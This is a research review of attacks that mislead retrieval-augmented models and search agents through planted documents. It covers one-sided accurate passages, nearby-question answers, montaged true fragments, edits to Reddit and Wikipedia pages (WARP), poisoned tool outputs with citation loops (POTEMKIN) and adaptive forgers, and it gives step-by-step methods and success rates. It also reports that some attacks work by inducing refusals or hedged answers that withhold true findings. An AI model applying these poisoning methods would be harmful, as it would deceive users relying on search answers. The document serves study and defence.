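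Zhang and colleagues report three measures based on these scores. The soft-failure rate is the share of answers that score from 2 to 3.5, and the hard-failure rate is the share that score below 2, mostly refusals. The third measure is the average distance from the target score of 3. The experiment included only questions whose answers scored at least 4 before the attack.

The researchers also separated this effect from crowding out. The system normally read five documents, and during the attack it read six, so the planted document didn't displace any of the others. The soft-failure rates were still high:

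| Model | Natural Questions | FiQA (finance) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.3% | 98.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.6% | 100% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2% | 75.4% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 77.3% | 41.3% |

On Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B, DEJA produced hard failures in 1.0% of answers, and the average distance from the target was 0.31. Jamming produced 39.0% soft failures and 33.3% hard failures on the same test, with an average distance of 1.57. The comparison favours DEJA because the researchers had to adapt jamming to a goal it wasn't designed for.

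Documents optimised on Llama-2-7B also worked on other models, causing soft failures in 67.0% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers, 71.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 47.3% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The rates for current large models could be lower, because all of these models are small or older and the two Qwen models were much less susceptible than the Llama models.

Reading more documents didn't help. For Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, the soft-failure rate was 96.7% with four documents and 98.9% with ten. Making the system check its work helped somewhat. In a separate test on the same dataset, the rate fell from 90.9% to 61.6% when the model verified its draft with follow-up questions, and to 66.7% with Self-RAG, a model trained to criticise what it retrieves. Checking the answer's citations lowered the rate only to 85.5%, since a hedged answer can cite the planted document accurately.

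The tested systems retrieved only once, whereas a search agent could look up the invented standards body, find no other mention of it, and discount the document. It could also use its remaining searches to investigate a dispute that doesn't exist. Training models to hedge less would be a poor remedy, because hedging is the right response when good sources really disagree.

### Which losses the agent could notice

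| How the document is lost | What the agent receives | How the agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Never indexed | Nothing | Only from another source that mentions the page |
| Ranked too low | Other documents | By searching with a different retriever, or following a link to the page |
| Refused | An error or a CAPTCHA | Directly, if its browsing tool reports the failure |
| Served in another version | A normal-looking page | By fetching the page again as a different visitor |
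| Retrieved but not used | The document itself | By rereading its own history |

A refused page is the clearest sign of missing evidence, because the agent knows the address of a page it couldn't read. The agent can't tell the motive from the error, since a site hiding one page can return the same error as a site that blocks all bots. With DEJA, nothing is missing from the history, so the agent can check whether the documents contradict each other or one of them merely claims that they do.

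## Can true statements alone mislead an agent?

Most planted documents described so far contain something invented, such as a nonexistent person or a false measurement. An adversary can also try to mislead an agent with accurate text alone. Researchers have tested three ways to do this: publishing only one side of a question, publishing the true answer to a slightly different question, and arranging true reports so that they suggest a false story. The error arises at a different point in each, which determines whether fact-checking could catch it.

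### Accurate passages on one side

In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) study an adversary that can add passages to a corpus but can't see the retriever, the model or the existing passages. The adversary picks an open-ended question, such as whether governments should regulate carbon emissions more strictly, and plants accurate passages that all favour one answer.

To automate this, the adversary needs to measure how one-sided a passage is. Wu and Saxena's measure, the polarization score, starts from sample passages that answer the same question from different viewpoints. Because the passages share a subject, their embeddings have much in common, and the direction in which they differ most probably reflects the main disagreement among them. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds this direction:

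$$u = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \text{Var}\big(u \cdot E(d)\big)$$

Here $E(d)$ is the embedding of passage $d$, and the variance is over the sample passages. A passage's score is its projection onto that direction, $\text{PS}(d) = u \cdot E(d)$.

For example, suppose a passage in favour has the embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$, a passage against has $(0.8, -0.6)$, and a neutral one has $(1, 0)$. The three differ far more in the second coordinate than in the first, so $u = (0, 1)$ and the scores are 0.6, −0.6 and 0. If the question's embedding is $(1, 0)$, both partisan passages have a similarity of 0.8 to it. A retriever that ranks by similarity alone gives them equal rank, and would fill the results with whichever side had more passages.

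The method uses no labels, so the direction it finds may not represent stance. The sample passages might differ more in tone, or in the part of the subject they cover. To check this, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate passages from 50 questions on a seven-point scale from opposing to supporting. The average rank correlation between these ratings and the polarization score was 0.896, where 1 would mean the same order. Both measures come from models, and Wu and Saxena do not establish how large a change in score would alter a human reader's view.

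The attack has four steps:

1. A language model writes eight passages on the question from different viewpoints.
2. The adversary scores them with an encoder of its own and picks the one at either extreme.
3. The model writes up to ten variants that keep that viewpoint but change the presentation, under instructions to stay accurate.
4. The adversary adds the variants to the corpus.

The main test used 452 open-ended questions and a corpus of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. The retriever returned five passages per question and had no defence. The ranges below cover attacks in both directions:

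| Planted passages | Planted share of the top five | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.06–0.07 |
| 10 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.01–0.02 |

A single planted passage reached the results almost every time, though it could take at most a fifth of the places. Ten planted passages left almost no room for anything else. The corpus made this easier because it held only about ten pages per question, far fewer than the open web would have for a disputed question.

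Wu and Saxena then measured how far the answers moved, as a percentage of their average distance from zero before the attack. A shift of 100% is as large as the lean of a typical unattacked answer.

| Model | 1 planted passage | 5 planted passages | 10 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79–100% | 132–179% | 140–178% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67–92% | 125–203% | 132–203% |
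| GPT-4.1 | 36–40% | 115–185% | 122–201% |

GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the three models, shifted its conclusions less than the others when it received one planted passage, but about as much once planted passages filled the results. The researchers had told all three to think critically and reach their own conclusion instead of summarising. A model can't recover passages that the retriever left out by thinking critically, and the request for a conclusion may have encouraged the models to take a side.

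Percentage shifts are hard to compare across datasets because the unattacked answers start from different averages. The shift on HotpotQA reached 454%, but the unattacked answers there averaged only 0.013 from zero, so the absolute shift was about half the largest one on the Wikipedia questions. The shift was at most 38% on a set of Reddit discussions, where there were about five times as many legitimate passages per question as the ten planted ones. Answers may therefore be harder to skew on subjects with many legitimate passages.

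An adversary can sway a model by planting only a minority of the documents. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, planted accurate passages supporting one side of each of 210 controversial questions. When these made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, models from four vendors all leaned toward the planted side. The lean grew with the planted share across the four levels tested.

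In these experiments, the error comes from how the passages were selected. Someone chose them because of the side they support, but the model, like the agent in the example with ten studies, treats them as if nobody had selected them.

### A true answer to a nearby question

The University of Hong Kong appointed 123 new academic staff in 2024 and 108 in 2023. Suppose an agent looking for the 2024 figure finds a page with the 2023 figure and answers 108. The page is accurate, but the agent has used its figure for the wrong year.

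Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, named this mistake and tested how easily an adversary could cause it. They took a question $q$ with the answer $a$ and had GPT-5.4 write a similar question $q'$ with a different answer $b$, for example by changing a date, a related person or the quantity requested. They then made ten records that state $b$ as the answer to $q'$, and asked the agent $q$. The records competed with real search results for ten places, which went to those most similar to the agent's query.

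The researchers used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and ran each question three times with the planted records and three times without. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with the average for each model in the last column:

| Agent's model | xbench | GAIA | BrowseComp-Plus | Humanity's Last Exam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B | 17.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
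| GPT-5 mini | 12.3 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3 | 5.3 | −9.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The average loss over the 12 pairs was 5.9 points, but the loss varied widely between models. Gemini lost almost nothing on average and improved on one benchmark. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for six of the losses, all with Tongyi or GPT-5 mini, and for Gemini's improvement.

Skill at ordinary questions doesn't explain the difference. On xbench without the planted records, Tongyi answered 69.3% correctly and Gemini 74.3%. In a sample of one run per question, both models received planted records in their results for all 100 questions. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs, and Gemini in two. When the researchers read runs in which Tongyi failed and Gemini didn't, they found Gemini more often kept to the exact condition in the question, such as the year.

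Accuracy alone understates the adversary's influence because it doesn't change when an agent replaces one wrong answer with another that the adversary chose. The agents gave exactly the adversary's nearby answer in 5.0% to 36.3% of runs, depending on the pair, although the highest rate varied widely from run to run. On xbench, GPT-5 mini gave it for 19.0% of the questions it normally answered correctly and 30.5% of those it normally got wrong.

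Repetition appears to make records more misleading. In a separate test with Tongyi, ten records about a single nearby question led to the nearby answer in 20.2% of runs, and accuracy was 49.5%. When the ten records covered several nearby questions, the rate was 15.0% and accuracy was 73.0%. Records with a labelled answer field led to the nearby answer slightly more often than plain prose did (23.0% compared with 19.0%). Records that appeared late in the search also did so more often than early ones (15% compared with 9%), but with 100 runs in each condition, this difference could be due to chance.

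A nearby answer can also steer what the agent searches for next. In one run, Tongyi had to find a chemical's identification number in the PubChem database, and the planted record gave a molecular weight of 325.8. Tongyi noted that the figure looked like a weight, not an identification number, but still searched for a compound with that weight and returned that compound's number.

As a simple defence, Zhang and colleagues instructed the agent to keep the original question fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. With GPT-5 mini on xbench, adoption of the planted nearby answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy under attack rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so most of the drop in adoption came from the agent giving other wrong answers instead.

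The experiment has two main limitations. Three annotators checked 40 of the rewritten questions and found that the nearby answer was wrong for the original question in every case, but they confirmed it as correct for the rewritten question in only 34, so some of the planted records may have been false. The researchers also simulated the web search to avoid contaminating the benchmarks, so they didn't test whether a real search engine would index such pages and rank them highly.

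### When the right evidence is also missing

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, compare this kind of evidence directly with falsehood. Each of their 959 multiple-choice questions comes with three short statements. One gives the correct answer. Another is true but concerns a different time, place or entity, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asks about 2015. A third is false and assigns the 2016 figure to 2015, so it supports the same wrong answer. Six open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, answered the questions. The results below cover only questions that a model had answered correctly with no statement at all:

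| Statement shown | Wrong answer, statement alone | Wrong answer, with the correct statement added |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

The false statement was far more effective than the true one, whether or not the correct statement was also present. The true one did considerable harm on its own, but almost none when the model also saw the correct statement. A wage for 2016 doesn't contradict a wage for 2015, so a model that sees both can use each for its own year. An adversary who plants nearby evidence therefore gains most by also withholding the right evidence, for instance by filling the top-k results.

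Telling models to ignore evidence that doesn't apply to the question isn't enough. When Wang and colleagues tried this, errors roughly halved, mostly because the models declined to answer, and accuracy fell even when the correct statement was present. When asked directly whether the true statement applied to the question, the models recognised the mismatch only 62.4% of the time, even though each statement named its year, place or entity. Even after recognising it, they chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of those questions.

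Unlike an agent, these models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. They were also given the correct statement. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could have found the right evidence, but the questions were hard and often took many steps to answer, while the planted record simply stated an answer. This probably explains why the agents lost accuracy even though nobody had removed anything from the web.

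### True fragments that suggest a false story

Film-makers have long known that viewers read a connection into shots shown one after the other. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, built an attack on this idea and named it Generative Montage. The adversary aims to make a reader believe a false hypothesis $H_f$ over the true one $H_r$ by showing it a sequence $S$ of fragments:

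$$P(H_f \mid S) > P(H_r \mid S), \quad \text{where every fragment in } S \text{ is true}$$

Three language models prepare the sequence:

- The Writer drafts an account from true posts about an event, choosing and wording them to favour the hypothesis.
- The Editor cuts the account into separate posts and orders them to suggest connections that none of the posts asserts.
- The Director plays the part of the reader, scores how convincing the result is, rejects anything it finds to be false, and sends the rest back with criticism.

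Fake accounts then publish the posts in the chosen order. Other models, acting as neutral analysts, read these posts along with ordinary ones and decide whether the hypothesis is true.

One hypothesis was that a particular police officer had been the first person killed in the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts described the officer outside the building, then a confrontation, the spread of a hashtag and a confirmed death. An analyst accepted the hypothesis with a confidence of 0.92 because the timeline suggested an early encounter. No post stated this conclusion, and the analyst inferred it by mistaking the order of the posts for the order of events.

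The data came from 4,950 Twitter posts about six news events and included 1,090 target hypotheses. Hu and colleagues tested 14 models from four families, although their abstract counts them as 14 families. Acting as analysts, the eight proprietary models adopted the target hypothesis in 74.4% of cases on average, and the six open-weight ones in 70.6%. The error got past each of two further checks more than half the time: a majority vote of five analysts, and a separate judge model that could read the original posts.

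Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, but their results give mixed support. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which its developers trained to reason at length, adopted the hypothesis 79.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Asking two models to reason step by step raised their rates by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points on one event. But in the proprietary families, larger and newer models adopted the hypothesis less often. The rate fell from 85.5% with GPT-4.1 nano to 65.9% with the full GPT-4.1, and from 91.5% with Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

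The order of the posts matters less than the attack's name implies. On the *Charlie Hebdo* posts, the full method succeeded in 77.0% of cases. The success rate fell to 69.7% without the Editor and to 63.5% without the Director's criticism, and it was 26.8% when a single model did all three jobs. Most of the effect therefore comes from choosing and wording the fragments. This is relevant to search agents because a retriever ranks documents by its own rule and would break up any order the adversary intended.

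It is also doubtful that every fragment was true. The Writer rewords its sources and may use deliberate ambiguity, and only another language model checks the result. Some published examples come close to stating the target outright. For the hypothesis that a missing aircraft left the radar at 9:39 UTC, one fragment gives a timestamp of 9:39 UTC, and for the hypothesis that a café held 13 hostages, one fragment reports a count of 13 people. An analyst who accepts those hypotheses is repeating a fragment more than connecting several. The targets also include rumours that the original dataset marks as unverified, so some of the hypotheses may have been true. The 70–75% averages are therefore weak evidence of how strongly true fragments alone can mislead, although the example of the police officer still illustrates the mechanism.

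### Why fact-checking can't settle these cases

Wu and Saxena ran their planted passages through WikiCheck, an automatic fact-checker that compares individual sentences with Wikipedia. It returned no verdict for about 70% of both planted and legitimate sentences. Among the sentences it could check, it found support for 73% in passages planted on one side of the questions and 79% in those planted on the other. The figure for legitimate passages was 63%, so a filter based on these results would have favoured the adversary.

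The numbers don't prove that the planted passages were more accurate. The legitimate passages came from Wikipedia, which the tool itself relies on, yet it contradicted 37% of their checkable sentences. Wu and Saxena suggest that many sentences are true only in their original context, which a checker loses when it evaluates them one at a time.

A perfect checker would still leave the problem unsolved. It examines each statement in a document, and the errors here lie elsewhere:

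| Attack | Where the error arises | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Bias Injection | In which passages the agent received | Evidence from the other side |
| Lazy Grounding | In matching the evidence to the question | Comparing the date, entity and quantity with those in the question |
| Generative Montage | In the connection drawn between fragments | Direct evidence about that connection |

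Checking the agent's answer instead of its sources helps in some of these cases. A checker with independent evidence could refute the false claim that "the university appointed 108 staff in 2024" or a wrong answer about who died first. But if the checker searches the same corpus with the same retriever, it may receive the same planted pages and confirm the mistake.

An answer skewed by one-sided passages is harder to refute because it may contain no false sentence. In an example from Wu and Saxena, the question is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, and the planted text reports that several parents noticed lasting fatigue in their children. The answer calls the vaccine generally safe but adds that it has raised concerns among some experts. A checker might object that parents aren't experts. But if the answer had attributed the concerns to parents, every sentence could pass, and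 the reader would still come away more worried than the evidence as a whole warrants. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual tests of RAG systems reward an answer for following its sources, so one that faithfully repeats one-sided sources scores well.

Correcting the sample requires some measure of which evidence is missing. Methods such as MMR, SMART, BRRA and Wu and Saxena's BiasDef therefore change which passages the retriever returns, without judging whether those passages are true.

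### Is this just advocacy?

Companies, campaigners and lawyers publish accurate, one-sided material every day, and most of them want it to rank highly. According to the models of rival senders, competition between opposed parties can help the reader. If publishing one side counts as an attack, so does much ordinary public debate, and a system that filtered out one-sided material would silence legitimate advocates along with manipulators.

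Nothing in an accurate passage distinguishes a manipulator's work from a sincere advocate's, so no filter that reads passages one at a time could separate them fairly. The experiments differ from ordinary advocacy in how the material reaches the reader. An advocate normally speaks once and under a recognisable name, whereas Wu and Saxena's adversary writes ten versions of one passage, and Hu and colleagues' adversary posts through a network of fake accounts. An agent that takes these for independent sources has a false belief about where its evidence came from, even if every sentence is true. Ten passages competing for five places also crowd out the other side's passages.

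Neither difference reliably separates deception from advocacy. A trade association whose members all publish similar pages can fill the top five results without deceiving anyone, and the agent's answer would be just as lopsided. For this reason, Yang and colleagues look at outcomes instead of motives. They see a problem only when a system keeps presenting one side across a whole set of questions, not when a single answer favours a policy. This standard allows anyone to advocate and makes whoever designs the retriever and the agent responsible for preventing one-sided results.

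When a question has a well-supported answer, such as whether a vaccine is safe, giving both sides equal space would itself misrepresent the evidence. The polarization score shows where an answer lies between the two sides, and a shift in the score shows how far an attack moved the answer, but neither shows which position is right.

The objection is even stronger for nearby evidence. A university that publishes its 2023 staff numbers has done nothing wrong, even if an agent misreads them. Zhang and colleagues describe a less innocent case, in which a seller writes a product page to match common requests for recommendations even though the product fails a condition in those requests. But the same kind of page can also help. When agents were asked how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released from 2000 to 2009, the planted record gave the number for 2001 to 2009, which was two. GPT-5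 mini answered two, but Tongyi noticed the different dates, went through the list of albums itself and correctly answered three.

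## How exposed are the search agents in use?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers inserted the planted text directly into the corpus or the search results. On the open web, a new page first has to rank highly in a search engine. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) notes that this is hard enough to sustain a search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year. The paper's attack, WARP, avoids much of the difficulty by adding text to a page that already ranks well.

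Anyone can comment on a Reddit thread or edit a Wikipedia article. The WARP attacker looks for a page of this kind that keeps appearing in searches on a topic, then adds a short passage to it. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or the search engine, or to know how users will phrase their questions.

### How often the same pages return

The attack can reach many users only if related questions lead to the same pages. Zhang and colleagues measure this as a page's recurrence:

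$$\rho(u) = \frac{\text{questions in the cluster for which the agent retrieves page } u}{\text{all questions in the cluster}}$$

They ran 176 questions in 11 clusters, on subjects such as cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding Mexican food near Austin. Three open-source research agents answered them, all using Google results and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The researchers counted pages from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, as user-generated:

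| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| User-generated share of pages | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| User-generated pages retrieved for two or more questions in a cluster | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Most questions that led to one such page | 13 | 16 | 11 |

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing two vacuum cleaners. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so an edit to one of those pages could affect users of both.

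Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because each cluster contains only one to three questions and ten rephrasings of each. The researchers also chose subjects on which they expected to find user-generated pages. For weight-loss supplements, no agent had more than one recurring page, perhaps because health authorities and similar sites dominate those results. The figures therefore apply to consumer questions where people value others' advice, not to searches in general.

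### One edit, many reports

Zhang and colleagues kept false text off the web by intercepting the search results on their way to the agent. Whenever a search returned the target page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the page's excerpt, which normally had about 25 words. If no search returned the page, the agent received unaltered results. In one run, Co-STORM listed an invented restaurant among real ones in Austin, called it highly recommended and cited the target page, a Reddit thread.

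These are the results with one edited page per cluster:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent received the edited page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports that named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The same, counting only runs that received the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of the generated reports cited the attacker's content. That range comes from the last row of the detailed results table, which counts mentions of the product and excludes runs that never received the edited page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the product. Editing three pages instead of one raised this to 33–46%.

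The test assumes that the search engine's short excerpt would contain the attacker's words, which the attacker can't ensure. A second test avoids this assumption by giving the agents complete Reddit threads, with about 130 words added to the end of three of them. Although the added text made up at most 4% of the retrieved content, 18–31% of all reports named the product. These figures are a better guide to what an ordinary comment could achieve.

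However, the researchers picked the target pages from the agents' own searches on the test questions, so a real attacker who had to guess would probably reach fewer runs. They also didn't measure how long such a comment would survive moderation. It could last a long time on a neglected page. They cite one editor of Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of invented articles on Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade.

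The subject also mattered. In runs that received the edited page, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of reports and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models treat an unknown currency with more caution, but each cluster has only 11 to 33 questions.

WARP promotes a product and doesn't hide anything. But if agents researching a topic keep returning to the same few editable pages, someone who deleted a warning from one of them could also affect many reports. Nobody has measured that version of the attack.

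### What the commercial tools cite

Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the same 176 questions, but could see only the pages that each report cited. User-generated pages made up 3 of OpenAI's 748 citations (0.4%) and 623 of Gemini's 5,157 (12.1%). Gemini cited 102 of these pages for more than one question in a cluster. It cited one of them, a YouTube video on cancelling a contract, for 19 questions.

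The gap doesn't show that OpenAI's tool is thirty times safer, because that tool cites about four pages per report, compared with 29 for Gemini, and either tool may read pages it doesn't cite. The 12.1% also overstates how much of Gemini's evidence outsiders could rewrite. Nearly a third of the citations in that 12.1% are to YouTube, where outsiders can add comments but can't change a video's title or description. Reddit accounts for about 7% of all Gemini's citations.

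The researchers didn't attack either product, because that would have required publishing false text on the live web. The headline of 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* therefore goes further than the experiment it reports. The evidence on commercial tools shows only that attackers have an opportunity. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, who found that outsiders could easily modify 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

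### Whether the agent endorses what it finds

Once a manipulated page is in the search results, whether it misleads the agent depends heavily on the model. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced either the first or the first three of ten real Google results with fake pages, assuming that the attacker had already managed to rank that high. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

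Each question came with six kinds of manipulation, for 264 attacked cases per model. Hidden text in a page and misleading excerpts hardly ever worked, succeeding in 0.3% to 2.4% of cases on average. A single page that imitated an institution succeeded in 14.2%, three apparently independent pages that agreed in 24.8%, and three pages that cited one another in 37.2%. The models varied even more:

| Model | Success, all six kinds | Success, three pages citing one another |
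|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 75.0% |
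| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 65.9% |

The most resistant models avoided being misled in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4 mini ran an average of only 1.4 searches per question and seems to have relied on what it learned in training.

On Gemini 3 Flash, one fake page succeeded in 39% of cases, two agreeing pages in 55%, and three in 77%. Extra copies of the same page made no difference, and neither did the position of the fake pages among the ten results. The model evidently treated three pages by one author as three pieces of evidence.

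A failed attack can still influence the answer. Chen and colleagues compared each answer with one from an unattacked run and scored how far it had moved towards the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attack used pages that cited one another and the agent didn't endorse the product, 15.0% of answers moved by at least 0.3. The share was 2.5% for hidden instructions, which almost never worked, so ordinary variation between runs explains little of the difference.

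Low scores did not carry over to a different kind of recommendation. The researchers asked two of the models which add-on to install for an AI agent called OpenClaw. With three fake pages in the search results, GPT-5.4 mini recommended an invented add-on in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it every time, but gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases without fake pages. In a related test on three agent platforms, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 invented add-ons.

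The software around the model also affects how often an attack succeeds. Running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw raised the fake institutional page's success rate by 31.8 percentage points, while the same change lowered the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7. A model's score may therefore not hold for a product built on it.

GPT-5.4 mini was one of the models tested, and it also drafted the fake pages and judged the answers. This overlap probably doesn't explain the ranking, because Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with GPT-5.4 mini's judgements on a sample, and the main patterns held when Claude rewrote the fake pages.

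### One false article at the top

Results were far worse in a world the models knew nothing about. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four small internets, each with about 20 invented websites, and filled them with thousands of articles on invented events. They wrote 587 questions that a strong model couldn't answer without searching, and ran each one ten times. In the attacked condition, one detailed false article ranked at the top of the agent's first search. All the other articles stayed in the index, and the agent could search any number of times.

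| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, one false article | Tool calls, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 and 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 and 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 and 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 and 1.13 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, almost never used the search tool and got almost nothing right, with or without the false article. People who tried a small sample of the questions scored 98% with normal search and 93% with the false article, so the task was feasible.

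The agents barely searched more when a false article contradicted the rest of the index, and they stayed confident in their wrong answers. The attacker hadn't removed any evidence, but an agent that stops searching after reading a convincing page doesn't see the rest.

Shah and Ozgur attribute the collapse to models trusting whatever ranks first. Their experiment can't establish this because the false article always came first. Position made no difference in Chen and colleagues' test on Gemini 3 Flash. A specific article written for the question's topic might have been just as persuasive in fifth place.

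The invented setting probably explains much of the contrast between GPT-5's 47-point fall and the low rates that Chen and colleagues found for some models. A model asked about antivirus software can compare an unknown brand with what it learned in training, but it had no such knowledge of an invented event. The closest real equivalents are obscure subjects and data voids. Newer models may also be more careful, but the two experiments had no model in common, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

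### Poisoned evidence and circular references

One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, appears in two of these experiments. It never endorsed the attacker's product in Chen and colleagues' test, but it gave wrong verdicts in 26.3% of its answers in a test by Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, introduces POTEMKIN, software that sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return.

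POTEMKIN's "breadth" attacks add false passages to the search results an agent uses to check whether a claim is true. With no attack, five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were wrong in an average of 7.9% of the cases where they gave a verdict. This rose to 40.2% when one passage in ten was false and 57.9% when five were, so most of the increase had occurred at one in ten. False passages in a neutral news style misled the models more often than those written in an academic style or as hedged rumour.

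The "depth" attacks steer the agent's route instead. The agent follows references through a collection of 9,878 real scientific papers, to which the researchers added fake papers that cite one another in a loop. An agent that follows them uses up its limit of ten tool calls without having to believe anything false. The researchers later ran both attacks on five newer models, with 100 cases per model and attack, of which between 81 and 100 gave valid results:

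| Model | Wrong verdicts, five of ten passages false | Runs that entered the loop | Paper visits spent on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to one attack barely predicts resistance to the other, but their results for whole models suggest some connection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best on both tests. In the older group, excluding a Llama model that rarely used its tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and Qwen2.5-72B did worst on both.

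The paper also reports that newer models still enter the loops about as often as older ones did, but seem to get out sooner. In loops of the same length, GPT-4o spent 43.2% of its visits on fake papers, more than twice GPT-5.2's share.

When the researchers rewrote true claims in cautious language, the models rejected 14.5% of them, compared with 6.8% when the wording was confident. An adversary might therefore suppress a true finding by restating it tentatively. But the percentages imply only about ten errors versus five, so the effect needs to be tested on a larger sample.

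### Attackers who adapt

All of these attacks stay the same however the agent responds. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that learns. For each question, a language model writes a forged document that competes with real ones for a place in the results. After each round, the attacker compares the agent's reasoning in the attacks that worked and those that failed, then rewrites its strategies. The defender's instructions then include a description of the current strategies.

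The researchers tested five Chinese models (Qwen-Turbo, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1) on 100 questions from each of three datasets. An attack counted as successful if the agent used the forged document as evidence, or if it found the evidence contradictory and refused to answer. Attacks succeeded 60.5–64.9% of the time in the three rounds, even after the defender had learned the attacker's current strategies. AuthChain, an older attack that doesn't adapt, reached 37.5% against a similarly informed defender.

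The adaptive attack has the higher combined rate only because it causes more refusals. Averaged across the published results for the last round, it got its forgery accepted in about 17% of cases and caused a refusal in 48%. For AuthChain, the fixed attack, the averages are 24% and 14%. A refusal spares the user a false answer but, like DEJA's vague answers, withholds a true one that the search had found.

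Warnings helped some models far more than others. In the first round on HotpotQA, GLM-5.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 30%, but recovered to 82% with a warning that described the strategies. Qwen3-Max's accuracy fell from 92% to 20% and recovered only to 22% with the warning.

The attacker in this experiment could read the agent's complete reasoning after every attempt, an advantage few real attackers would have. Wang and colleagues used short factual questions in a closed test environment, so they don't claim the results apply to tools that write long research reports.

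### Reports from outside the laboratory

User-generated text has already ended up in a commercial product's answers without an attacker putting it there. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, a suggestion from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

People are now trying to produce such effects deliberately. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of a biohacking forum accuse peptide and hormone therapy sellers of covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up the posts. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects. Their account is good evidence of attempts, but they could not see whether any chatbot's answers changed.

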